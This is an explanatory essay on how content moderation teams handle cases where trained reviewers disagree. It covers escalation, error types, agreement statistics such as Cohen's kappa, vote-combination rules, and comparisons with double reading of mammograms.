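# How companies decide ambiguous safety cases when their reviewers disagree

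## What a split judgment is and who handles it

Trust and safety is the technology industry's name for writing and enforcing a company's rules on harmful use. The people who do it, some staff and many contractors, decide whether a post, an account or a conversation with a chatbot breaks those rules, and what should happen if it does. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) traces the term back to at least 1999, with eBay among its early users, and cites an industry estimate of more than 100,000 people in the field worldwide. Much of their work is routine, but some cases are split judgments, in which qualified reviewers who have seen the same material reach different decisions and the company must still decide whether to act.

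Suppose a man has spent three weeks using a chatbot to work on what he calls a novel. Its narrator has lost his job at a warehouse and plans to go back with a gun. Most of the man's messages are about the writing, such as how to tighten the dialogue or whether the first chapter drags. Then he names a real industrial estate and asks how long the police would take to reach it on a weekday morning. A month earlier, in a separate conversation, he had asked how to contest a dismissal.

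Two reviewers read all of it. Ruth thinks it is a novel, because writers research their settings, the drafts show real revision, and plenty of people who lose a job write about it. Karim, who had the same training on the same policy, thinks the man is using a character as cover for working out a plan. Neither has overlooked anything, so the company can't settle the disagreement by showing Ruth something she missed, as it might if Karim alone had seen the conversation about the dismissal.

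### Who sees the case

Software usually screens content first. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company scans ChatGPT with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat"), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match uploads against known material. Trained staff then read whatever the software has flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can find a violation or a sign that the user may commit violence, send the case on for closer human review, or dismiss it as low risk. Social media platforms divide the work in much the same way. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes algorithms that sort content first and pass unclear or sensitive cases to people. In theory this leaves people more time for difficult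 cases, but HIIG reports that this doesn't always happen in practice.

The first person to review a case often works for an outside vendor rather than the platform. *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, from the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes the usual arrangements. Vendors hire and supervise reviewers at their own sites, and the platform does not choose them. In-house contractors, on terms of perhaps six or twelve months, take on new processes whose rules are still changing. The company's own specialists, who know a particular country or have experience as investigators, take the high-risk cases, and they see tens or hundreds of these where the vendors see thousands. These groups also have different levels of access. A vendor's reviewer may be able to read a reported message but not the rest of the sender's inbox, so some apparent splits between a frontline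 reviewer and a specialist are only differences in what each could read.

Escalation means passing a case to people with more expertise or authority. Beyond the specialists, these can include people whose main job is not reviewing content. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* describes policy writers who draft the rules and also brief senior leaders on live situations and recommend what to do. Lawyers advise on legal risk. A law enforcement response team assesses demands from the police and may work with outside agencies to help a person in crisis. OpenAI also consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. An executive may make the final decision on a few cases. In a very young company, one person can fill all these roles. TSPA's *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team* notes that this person's decisions are often ad hoc and may go untracked.

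### What the company can do

The possible outcomes run roughly from mild to severe:

- do nothing and close the case;
- attach a label to a public post, or send the user a warning;
- remove the content, or stop the user from sharing it;
- limit or ban the account;
- make a law enforcement referral, meaning that the company tells the police about a user without any legal demand to do so.

Companies have some discretion over which to choose. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the factors as legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any past or repeat violations. Companies have more discretion over the last item on the list, proactive referral, which TSPA's *Trust & Safety Fundamentals* treats as optional.

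Reviewers can therefore agree about the violation and still disagree about what to do. Suppose Ruth concedes that the question about police response times breaks a rule against seeking operational detail, whatever the purpose. She would send a warning, while Karim still wants a ban and a call to the police. The man's messages are enough to show that he broke the rule, but the case for a referral depends on what he is going to do, and the messages are only evidence of that. OpenAI also treats bans and referrals as separate decisions. It keeps most bans, including bans for violence, between itself and the user, and notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It describes its referral criteria as flexible, because a user may never mention the target, the means or the timing of an attack. That is sensible, since people planning violence have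 no reason to tell a chatbot every detail, but it also leaves Ruth and Karim more room to disagree.

Each outcome also has drawbacks. Karim could say that a ban leaves a dangerous man just as dangerous and means the company can no longer observe him. Ruth could answer that the company can restore an account on appeal, but nobody can undo a police visit to a novelist's home. Some measures fall between these outcomes. OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when its systems and reviewers detect possible acute distress, and in April 2026 it was preparing a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Neither measure helps much when the user is an adult who hasn't named a contact.

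### How a decision can be wrong

Two errors matter most in what follows. A wrongful action is one taken against someone who broke no rule or posed no danger. A missed harm is a failure to act on a real violation or danger. Engineers call these false positives and false negatives. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* lists them as the first two of four kinds of error.

| Kind of error | What it means | In the novelist's case |
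|---|---|---|
| False positive (wrongful action) | The company acts when it should not | It bans a man who was writing a novel |
| False negative (missed harm) | The company does not act when it should | It closes the file on a man who was planning an attack |
| Wrong selection | The company acts, but takes the wrong action or applies the wrong policy | It sends a warning where its own rules call for a ban |
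| Technical error | The decision was right on the information available, but something interfered | The review tool failed to load the conversation about the dismissal, or the ban never took effect |

The harm an error does varies a great deal within each row, which a count of errors would not show. TSPA compares accidentally banning a user who has been inactive for years with accidentally banning a major company that depends on the platform every day.

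Reducing one of the first two errors tends to increase the other. The usual measures are precision, the share of a team's actions that were correct, and recall, the share of real violations that the team acted on. Alex Stamos (2026), in *How do Tech Companies Work*, a lecture for Stanford's course on trust and safety, calls the relation between the two "a constant tug of war." If a team bans 100 accounts and 80 of them had broken the rule, its precision is 80 percent. If 160 accounts had broken the rule, its recall is 50 percent. Banning on weaker evidence would catch more of the 80 violators it missed, but it would also ban more people like Ruth's novelist.

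Recall is also much harder to measure, because it depends on violations that nobody caught. Appeals are a cheap way to find mistakes, but as TSPA points out, they mainly reveal false positives, such as a wrongly banned novelist, because a man whose plan went unnoticed has no reason to complain. To find the rest, a company has to pay people to review a sample of past decisions again. Individual reviewers may learn even less than the company. The practitioner Michael Ong, in *Mapping the Ethical Dimensions of Trust & Safety Work*, writes that people in the field almost never find out whether their decisions were correct. Ruth and Karim may therefore disagree again next month without knowing who was right this time.

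### Small teams and large operations

How much people can debate such a case depends heavily on the size of the operation. Robyn Caplan's *Content or Context Moderation* describes three approaches, based on interviews with 10 major platforms. "Artisanal" teams are small and in-house, work mostly by hand, and tend to write and enforce the rules in the same place. "Industrial" operations are global, rely on automation, and separate the people who write policy from those who enforce it. "Community-reliant" platforms, such as Reddit, leave much of the enforcement to volunteers. Caplan finds that each approach makes a different trade-off between judging content in context and treating similar cases the same way.

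In an artisanal team, Ruth and Karim could talk the case over. TSPA's *Policy Models*, which gives Patreon and Vimeo as examples of such teams, describes a weekly "edge cases" meeting where moderators and policy staff go through content that the existing rules handled badly. The person who wrote the rule may well attend, and the rule may change as a result.

Facebook once worked more like this. In 2009, 150 of its 850 employees handled moderation, according to Tarleton Gillespie's *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (2018). Growth made that impossible, and platforms turned to contractors who might spend a few seconds on each complaint. Blackwell says the typical contract moderator handles hundreds of items a day, under complex policies that change often. A company with thousands of reviewers in different countries can't count on them to share a sense of what a rule means, so it writes detailed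 instructions to explain what a small team could work out by talking.

Besides cost, the need for consistency across many cases is a serious argument for this. Gillespie quotes Twitter's head of trust and safety as saying in 2014 that if 99.999 percent of tweets posed no risk, the remainder would still be roughly 150,000 a month. A Facebook policy manager told Gillespie that at such a scale there is "no such thing as a true edge case," only cases that come up more or less often. A company that receives a hundred violent novels set in real places has reason to want the same answer for all of them, which a hundred separate discussions would probably not produce.

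When one reviewer decides each item, many splits never come to light, because a disagreement arises only if a second person looks at the item through a quality check, an appeal or an escalation. Large companies do make exceptions. TSPA reports that many teams use a simple industrial process to decide whether someone has made a threat and a more detailed, artisanal one to decide whether the threat is credible or imminent. High-profile incidents often get the slower treatment too, because errors there have worse consequences. OpenAI's process is roughly similar, moving from an automated flag to a trained reviewer to an in-depth investigation.

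The industrial model is changing as software takes over work that contractors used to do. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta, which had paid reviewers at firms such as Accenture, would cut back on outside vendors. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reported that language models had already replaced half of human review requests, with nine in ten planned for certain types of content by the end of the year. Stamos expects the people who now manage vendors to manage AI systems instead, with humans reviewing edge cases. That would leave human reviewers with a larger proportion of cases like the novelist's, provided the software identifies them as hard.

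Some of Meta's content decisions also go to the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta funds and that publishes the reasons for its rulings. Stamos says the board has warned that automated enforcement removes too much satire, journalism and protest while missing harmful content designed to evade detection.

### What the evidence can show

Outsiders seldom see how companies decide these cases because staff are bound by non-disclosure agreements. Blackwell observes that most academic work on the subject therefore relies on assumptions about what practitioners do. To address this, Blackwell ran workshops with 33 practitioners. Workshops and interviews provide more points of view than a single witness can, but they record what people say about their work rather than what is in the case files.

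Leaked rulebooks show what a company told its reviewers to do. They are valuable because public rules are a poor guide to internal ones. Gillespie found that community guidelines differ from reviewers' instructions in spirit, emphasis and detail. But a rulebook can't show how a tired reviewer applies those instructions after hundreds of items in a day. Ong, drawing on legal scholarship about prosecutors, argues that policies leave considerable room for human judgment in individual decisions. Split judgments occur where reviewers have this discretion.

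A memoir can describe how split judgments are handled, but only from its writer's position. A former executive remembers the disputes that reached executives and knows little about the thousands that did not, while a former contractor knows the review queue but may never have heard what happened to a case after escalating it.

Company posts are best read as statements of intention. In March, Meta promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people would keep making the most complex, high-impact decisions, including the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. By November, Meta employees were telling the Guardian about "skeleton teams" and AI systems that missed nuance, particularly outside English, according to Maggie Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made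 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, because the average over all enforcement can improve while ambiguous cases get worse, if those cases are a small enough part of the total. The employees see failures directly but may not know the overall rate.

Complaints in lawsuits contain allegations, but they sometimes also quote internal messages that no company would have published. A quoted message deserves more weight than the plaintiff's account of events, though the plaintiff's lawyers chose which messages to quote and where to cut them, and they filed before the company had answered.

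## How often trained reviewers disagree, and why

One of the few large public records of moderators overruling each other comes from Reddit, where volunteers run the communities and some publish their logs. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) gathered five years of logs from 24 communities, covering 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove a post or comment. They called a case disputed when at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same item, such as one removing a comment and another restoring it. They treated the last moderator's action as the correct answer.

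Disputed cases made up 13.5 percent of the logged actions, which the paper reports as one case in seven. The share of comments in dispute is probably lower, because a disputed comment has at least two actions by definition, while most comments in the logs have only one. If 13.5 percent is a share of actions, at most about 8 percent of the 3.7 million comments were disputed. The logs also miss some disagreement, because they don't show when a moderator disliked a colleague's decision but let it stand.

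Many of the disputes were between a person and a bot. Communities use bots to delete comments containing certain words, and one bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched "tren". Bots were involved in 46 percent of the disputed actions. Yet Alipour and colleagues also report that 87 percent of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human, which seems inconsistent with the first figure. By either figure, a large share of the total is people correcting a word filter, which has little to do with a disagreement like Ruth and Karim's.

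Moderators and bots gave a readable reason for only about 594,000 comments. Among those, trolling made up almost 10 percent of disputed cases and 5 percent of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (users of one community descending on another to sway its discussions) were also more common among the disputes. Suicide accounted for 1.5 percent of disputed cases and almost none of the rest. Moderators rarely disagreed about formatting. Anyone can check a comment's length, but moderators have to judge what the writer meant to decide whether a comment is trolling.

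When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting beginners. It could equally mean that senior moderators get the last word. The 51-day difference is also small in communities where some moderators had served for years.

### How language models did on the same cases

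To see how much the text of a comment gave away, the researchers trained a small language model to predict the final decision from the text, then compared it with a guess that ignored the text. The measure is called pointwise V-information:

PVI = log₂ p(decision | text) − log₂ p(decision)

Suppose moderators remove half of all comments, so a guess made without reading the comment gives either decision a probability of 0.5. If the model gives the actual decision a probability of 0.8 after reading the comment, the PVI is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68. If the model gives it only 0.25, the PVI is −1, meaning that the text made the model less likely to predict the actual decision. Disputes between humans almost always had lower scores than undisputed human decisions. Disputes that involved a bot had higher scores, as one would expect if the bot had made a mistake.

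Alipour and colleagues then gave six larger models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, a balanced set of 24,000 comments along with each community's description and rules. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which averages how well a model handles approvals and removals; 1 is perfect, and random guessing gets about 0.5. The models scored 0.58 to 0.61 on undisputed human decisions. On disputes between humans they scored 0.39 to 0.52, so the best model did about as well as random guessing.

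The results suggest that the comment and the rules together often don't determine what moderators will do. The experiment doesn't quite establish the paper's conclusion that better models may not solve the problem. The models never saw the rest of the thread or the user's history, both of which a moderator could look up, and all six are well behind the best models of late 2026. They also scored poorly on undisputed cases.

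### Why raw agreement misleads

The direct way to measure disagreement is to have two reviewers judge the same items without seeing each other's answers. Suppose Ruth and Karim review 1,000 conversations this way.

| | Karim flags it | Karim does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth flags it | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Ruth does not | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 920 of the 1,000 conversations, or 92 percent, but nearly all of that agreement is about conversations that neither would flag. If each had flagged 100 conversations at random, both would have flagged 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1) and neither would have flagged 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), so they would still have agreed on 82 percent.

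Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two reviewers achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two reviewers, Ruth and Karim, flagged 140 conversations between them. Each flagged 100, but they both flagged only 60 of the same ones. If Ruth flags a user, there is therefore a 40 percent chance that Karim would not have flagged them.

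The distortion gets worse as violations get rarer. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a study of posts from Myanmar, gives the extreme example of 100 posts, only one of which is hateful. If one reviewer flags that post and the other flags nothing, they agree 99 percent of the time, but their kappa is zero.

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets under definitions taken from Twitter's own policy. On scams, raw agreement was above 97 percent, but Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, averaged only 0.25 across eight languages. On the main task, sorting tweets into hateful, merely offensive and neutral, the overall kappa was 0.50, with averages from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. A low kappa doesn't prove that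 reviewers were careless, since rarity alone can lower it. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the low scam figure partly to rarity.

Some companies don't publish how often their reviewers agree, and those that do tend to give the raw percentage. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judging whether the chatbot's replies were acceptable agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, and how much depends on the share of replies they approved. At 74 percent agreement, the middle of the range, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.48 if each clinician approved half the replies and 0.19 if each approved 80 percent.

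### Four causes of disagreement

One practitioner told Blackwell that "no matter how toxic something is, there will still be some disagreement," and that there is much more over borderline material. A kappa measures how much reviewers disagree, but a company needs their reasons to understand why. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of software agents that moderate content, distinguishes agents that understand a post differently from agents that understand it the same way but reach opposite decisions. Ruth and Karim have disagreed in both ways. At first they disagreed about whether the man was writing a novel. Later they agreed that his question broke a rule but disagreed about whether to call the police.

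The simplest cause of disagreement is a vague rule. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that reviewed Facebook posts in Phoenix. Facebook's standards did not explicitly prohibit images of erotic choking. According to three former moderators, a team leader decided to allow such images unless the fingers depressed the skin. Another site could easily have drawn the line elsewhere, and more training would not have prevented this, because no one had chosen an interpretation for trainers to teach.

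Writing clearer rules reduces disagreement up to a point. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators judged censored Arabic posts from Facebook twice, once under the company's rules and once by their own opinion. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52 with the rules and 0.37 without. But each clarification can create new borderline cases. In early 2019 Facebook told moderators to make allowances for recent heartbreak, so "I hate all men" still broke the rules, but not if it was posted after a breakup. Someone then had to decide how recent the breakup had to be. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, describes policy writers trying to account for an ever-growing number of such cases.

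Even when a rule is clear, a reviewer may be unable to apply it because context is missing. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how well models apply moderation rules, marks a case as underdetermined when a missing fact could change the outcome, and treats a rule that allows incompatible readings as a separate problem. One Reddit comment that human moderators disagreed about and eventually removed reads, in full, "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment." Nothing in the comment explains the removal, so the reason, if there was a good one, must lie in the thread or in what the moderators knew about the user.

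Training can teach reviewers to notice that a fact is missing and ask for it, but they can get it only with wider access, and sometimes nobody has it. In the novelist's case, the missing fact is what the man intends to do.

#### When the reviewers want different things

Reviewers may disagree because they have different values, even when they apply the same detailed rule to the same material. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide, then used it to rate each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm.

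The raters' agreement was poor on all eight factors. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters and other error. Values under 0.40 count as poor, and these ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those the raters disagreed on most, though the difference was modest. Scores differed from their average by about 0.60 of a point for replies about suicide, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit disorder.

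Agreement was worst on whether the chatbot made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 96 percent of the replies that a colleague gave a 4. According to interviews, the psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to remind users outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while the colleague thought it enough that the chatbot didn't pose as a therapist and suggested professional help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 would have produced a 3, a score neither of them thought was right.

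Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would fix this, because the raters understood the instructions and one of them would have had to abandon a considered clinical view. They seem right that training wouldn't have changed the psychiatrists' beliefs, but it could have changed their scores. A stricter guide could have required an explicit reminder, and all three could have learned to check for one. Their scores would then have matched, even though they still disagreed about what keeps a patient safe. A company can likewise tell Ruth and Karim how much weight to give the risk of a shooting against the risk of sending police to an innocent man's door. That would settle the disagreement by choosing a side, and the people who write the policy would have to defend that choice. The study had only three raters, so it can't show how common such conflicts are.

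#### Inconsistency and fatigue

Some disagreement comes from how instructions reach reviewers rather than from any difference in principle. A former moderator told Newton that after the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers posted an order to delete a video, then reversed it in another post within hours. Staff followed whichever post appeared at the top of their internal news feed. TSPA gives the example of an office where everyone makes the same mistake because a training update never properly reached them.

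Tiredness may also make reviewers disagree, though the evidence is mixed. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that online pieceworkers stayed consistent over long periods on the same task. But those workers could stop whenever they liked, and the same paper cites Air Force research in which airmen's performance kept getting worse over long mandatory shifts. Newton's moderators, who worked fixed shifts and judged up to 400 items a day at under 30 seconds each, may have been more like the airmen.

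Training and routine checks help most here. In the Myanmar study, pairs of annotators who knew the country's politics but not the study of hate speech practiced in repeated rounds, and their average agreement rose from 69 to 93 percent by the fourth round. Raw agreement has the weakness already described, but a rise that large suggests that many of the early splits were misunderstandings. To catch lapses of attention, Tonneau and colleagues hid four known violations in every batch of 2,500 tweets and made anyone who missed one redo the batch. TSPA describes a related check, in which a company sends cases it has already decided back through the queue. If Ruth gives two different answers to the same case, her values and the wording of the rule are unlikely to be the reason. Exhaustion calls for shorter shifts or fewer items rather than more practice.

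### Disagreement between people and language models

Replacing reviewers with a model removes some of this inconsistency, but the harder disagreements remain. Tonneau and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's judgments with their human labels and found that it caught most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many harmless ones. The dedicated hate speech classifiers they tested could not combine high precision with high recall either. Those classifiers mostly misjudged tweets that were crude or aggressive without attacking a protected group, and tweets that quoted hate in order to discuss it. The human annotators had agreed only moderately on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, so some of a model's apparent errors may be defensible readings.

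*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examined this by giving two models the full moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. For one post, the first model focused on an attack on Christian sentiments and chose the label "intolerance", while the second focused on the crude language and chose "rude". When the models disagreed, they usually cited different parts of the policy. Two of the researchers then independently judged which model had the better answer in each dispute, and the kappa for their agreement was 0.27. A company that ran only one of these models would not see these disputes, and might mistake the consistent use of one reading of the policy for accuracy.

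### How audits score a reviewer

In the Phoenix office, as Newton describes it, a moderator made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of them to audit, a better-paid Cognizant employee reviewed those, and Facebook's own staff then checked some of the reviews. These audits produced an "accuracy" score, with a target of 95 percent. Removing a post for the wrong reason counted as an error even if removal was correct. Moderators who scored below 95 percent risked losing their jobs. The target at Cognizant's Tampa site was 98 percent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019).

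The sample is small for such a demanding target. A moderator judged on 50 decisions can make at most two errors and still meet it. Someone who agrees with the auditors 95 percent of the time in the long run would still make three or more errors in about 46 percent of weeks, purely by chance.

The larger problem is that accuracy here meant agreement with the auditor. One moderator pointed out to Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, his decision would count as correct. A careful reviewer can also lose points for reasonable decisions. Suppose five of Ruth's 50 audited cases depend on a rule with two reasonable readings, and she and the auditor read it differently. She scores 90 percent, though none of her decisions was careless. A colleague who has no view of the rule but has learned how this auditor marks gets all five right.

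Reviewers could appeal, which they called "getting the point back," but Cognizant had begun to require a subject expert to approve an appeal before it could go forward. Moderators were angry enough to threaten one auditor in the car park, and the auditor started bringing a gun to work.

There is a reasonable case for scoring reviewers against an official answer. A platform has the right to decide what its own rules mean, and users are better off if the answer doesn't depend on who reviews their case. But scoring also teaches reviewers to predict the official answer. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) examined Community Notes, where volunteers on X rate notes that add context to posts and are scored by whether they agree with the eventual consensus. Volunteers with minority views tended to shift towards the expected result, and engagement with controversial posts fell. Paid reviewers who can lose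 their jobs presumably have more reason to conform. A company that relies on several votes, or on reviewers escalating their doubts, then loses some of the independent judgment it pays for.

An audit doesn't have to count every difference as a mistake. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) lets a reversed decision count as an error only if the second reviewer saw the same evidence and context, used the same version of the policy and required the same degree of certainty. By that standard, an auditor who has read the novelist's conversation about his dismissal can't mark down a reviewer who never had access to it. The standard doesn't resolve cases where all these conditions are met and the rule supports both answers. A company could look for those cases by giving some audited items to a second auditor who doesn't know what the first decided. If the two auditors also disagree, the item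 should go to the people who write the policy, and Ruth should get her point back.

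## How several reviewers' votes become one decision

A company that asks more than one person to review a case needs a rule for combining their answers. With a single reviewer it needs no such rule, but the decision can depend on who is available. The novelist keeps his account if Ruth reviews his file and loses it if Karim does, and the company never learns that the two would have disagreed.

In a blind second review, two people judge the case without seeing each other's answers. This reveals disagreement but may leave one vote each way. The company can then act if either reviewer would, act only if both would, or ask someone else.

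When two reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third can always break the tie. If the third reviewer works to the same standard and doesn't know how the other two voted, the result is the same as a majority vote of three. It also takes less work, because the third reviewer reads only the disputed cases. But a tie-breaker may well be more senior and know that the other two disagreed, which could affect the answer.

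A panel with an odd number of members can't tie on a yes-or-no question, but it can fail to produce a majority when there are several possible actions. Suppose Ruth wants a warning, Karim wants a ban, and their colleague Mei would close the case. Because these actions run from mild to severe, the company can choose the middle one, a warning. Two of the three reviewers want at least that, and only one wants anything stronger. Under a unanimity rule, the company doesn't act whenever reviewers disagree, so Ruth's vote alone would prevent the man from being banned, however many others side with Karim.

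### The same reviewers under different rules

Suppose three reviewers each catch 80 percent of real violations and wrongly flag 10 percent of innocent items, and their mistakes are independent. If one vote is enough to act, the company misses a violation only when all three reviewers miss it, which happens 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³), so it catches 99.2 percent of violations. But it leaves an innocent item alone only when all three clear it, which happens 72.9 percent of the time (0.9³), so it wrongly flags 27.1 percent of innocent items.

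For a majority, the chance that exactly two reviewers flag an item has to be added to the chance that all three do:

- violations caught: 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 89.6 percent
- innocent items wrongly flagged: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent

Requiring a unanimous vote catches 51.2 percent (0.8³) of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent (0.1³) of non-violating items. The last two columns below show the results of each rule for 1,000 items, of which 100 are real violations.

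| Rule | Violations caught | Innocent items wrongly flagged | Caught, of 100 | Wrongly flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 10% | 80 | 90 |
| Three reviewers, one vote is enough | 99.2% | 27.1% | 99 | 244 |
| Three reviewers, majority | 89.6% | 2.8% | 90 | 25 |
| Three reviewers, unanimity | 51.2% | 0.1% | 51 | 1 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. Before anyone reviews a case, a manager who replaces the one-vote rule with unanimity has chosen to miss 48 more violations in order to spare 243 innocent users.

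A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, which is the main argument for paying for more reviews. A company can limit the extra cost by sending an item to a third reviewer only when the first two disagree. Two reviewers would split on 194 of these 1,000 items, so this takes 2,194 reviews instead of 3,000.

The choice between the three-person rules depends on how bad each kind of error is. Compared with a majority, the one-vote rule catches about 10 more violations and flags about 219 more innocent items, so it is better only if a missed violation is at least 23 times as bad as a wrongful action. Missing a possible shooting may well be that much worse than wrongly taking a closer look at an account, but the case is much weaker if the action is sending police to someone's home. A company could therefore reasonably let one vote open an investigation but require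 unanimity for a referral to the police.

### Weighting reviewers by their record

All these rules count a careless reviewer's vote the same as a careful one's. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating each person's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It treats those answers as correct and calculates how often each reviewer flagged violations and how often they flagged acceptable items. It then recalculates the probability that each item is a violation, giving more weight to reviewers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

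Suppose Ruth catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent items, while Karim catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent. A flag from Ruth is eight times as likely on a violation as on an innocent item, and a flag from Karim is three times as likely. If one item in ten is a violation, the probability of a violation is about 73 percent when both flag an item, 11 percent when only Ruth does and 7 percent when only Karim does. Exact ties become rare, but the company still has to decide how high a probability justifies acting.

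*QUEST* (2021), a paper on simulating moderation queues, describes CLARA, a system Facebook has used to combine several reviewers' decisions based on an estimate of each reviewer's pattern of errors.

The weakness of this method is that it estimates each reviewer's reliability from how much they agree with the others. If the other two reviewers had agreed with each other, it would have treated the psychiatrist who wanted chatbots to say outright that they weren't professionals as inaccurate. Giving the dissenter less weight makes sense when that person is tired or confused, but when the disagreement is about values, it discounts a considered view because few people hold it.

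### The jury theorem and shared mistakes

The classic mathematical argument for larger panels is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives the usual statement: if each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, a majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows and approaches certainty. For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

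P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. If each reviewer is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. The same formula works in reverse. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the figures are 35, 25 and 2 percent.

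Ambiguous cases can violate both conditions. Suppose the novelist really is planning an attack, but reviewers can't read the conversation about his dismissal. Most sensible people might conclude from the rest that he is writing a book. Each reviewer is then more likely to be wrong than right, and a panel of 101 would almost certainly clear him.

Reviewers' errors aren't independent, because the reviewers share a rulebook, a training course and a screen that shows them all the same extract. Suppose, in the earlier example, that half of each reviewer's wrong flags come from innocent items that would alarm anyone, such as a novel that names a real industrial estate. Those items make up 5 percent of the innocent ones, and all three reviewers flag them. Each reviewer still wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent items, but the unanimity rule now wrongly flags 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Similarly,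 if one violation in ten looks harmless to everybody, the one-vote rule can't catch more than 90 percent of violations, however many reviewers vote.

Trained people do make the same mistakes. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports how pairs of readers in England judged the same breast X-rays blind, each deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. Among 309,818 women who had been screened before and had no recorded cancer, both readers recalled 4,924. If their false alarms had been independent, they would both have recalled only about 261. Among 5,577 women who did have cancer by the end of the next screening round, neither reader recalled 44 percent, compared with the 24 percent expected if their decisions had been independent. Some of those cancers weren't yet visible, so extra readers couldn't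 have found them.

The theorem doesn't apply to some disagreements. If Ruth and Karim agree on the facts but differ over how much risk justifies calling the police, there may be no correct answer for a larger panel to converge on. Counting votes then shows which view is more common among reviewers.

### Double reading of mammograms

Unlike most trust and safety work, breast screening offers a way to find out later who was right. In England two readers examine each mammogram, and when they disagree a third reader or a group decides. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) measured what the second reader added, using a year of routine records on 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76 percent of women. At least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19 percent, and 4.08 percent were recalled after the disagreements were settled. The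 second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers detected, or almost 9 percent.

Double reading found more cancers than single reading while recalling fewer women. But the extra cancers tended to be smaller and lower grade, and some might never have caused harm. The count of detected cancers also excludes any that the tie-breakers wrongly dismissed.

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in a Norwegian screening programme. The two readers of each mammogram meet to discuss any case that at least one of them found suspicious, and consult a third reader if they can't agree. Cases on which the two readers had initially disagreed accounted for 23 percent of the cancers found at screening. After discussion, the readers dismissed 30,242 cases, and 117 of those women (0.39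 percent) were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years, before their next screening. The rate was 0.17 percent among women whom neither reader had flagged.

Most dismissals were therefore sound, but a flag still carried information after a meeting had rejected it. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest following up women according to their individual risk. A trust and safety team could similarly look at the novelist's account again in a month, even if Karim has lost the vote.

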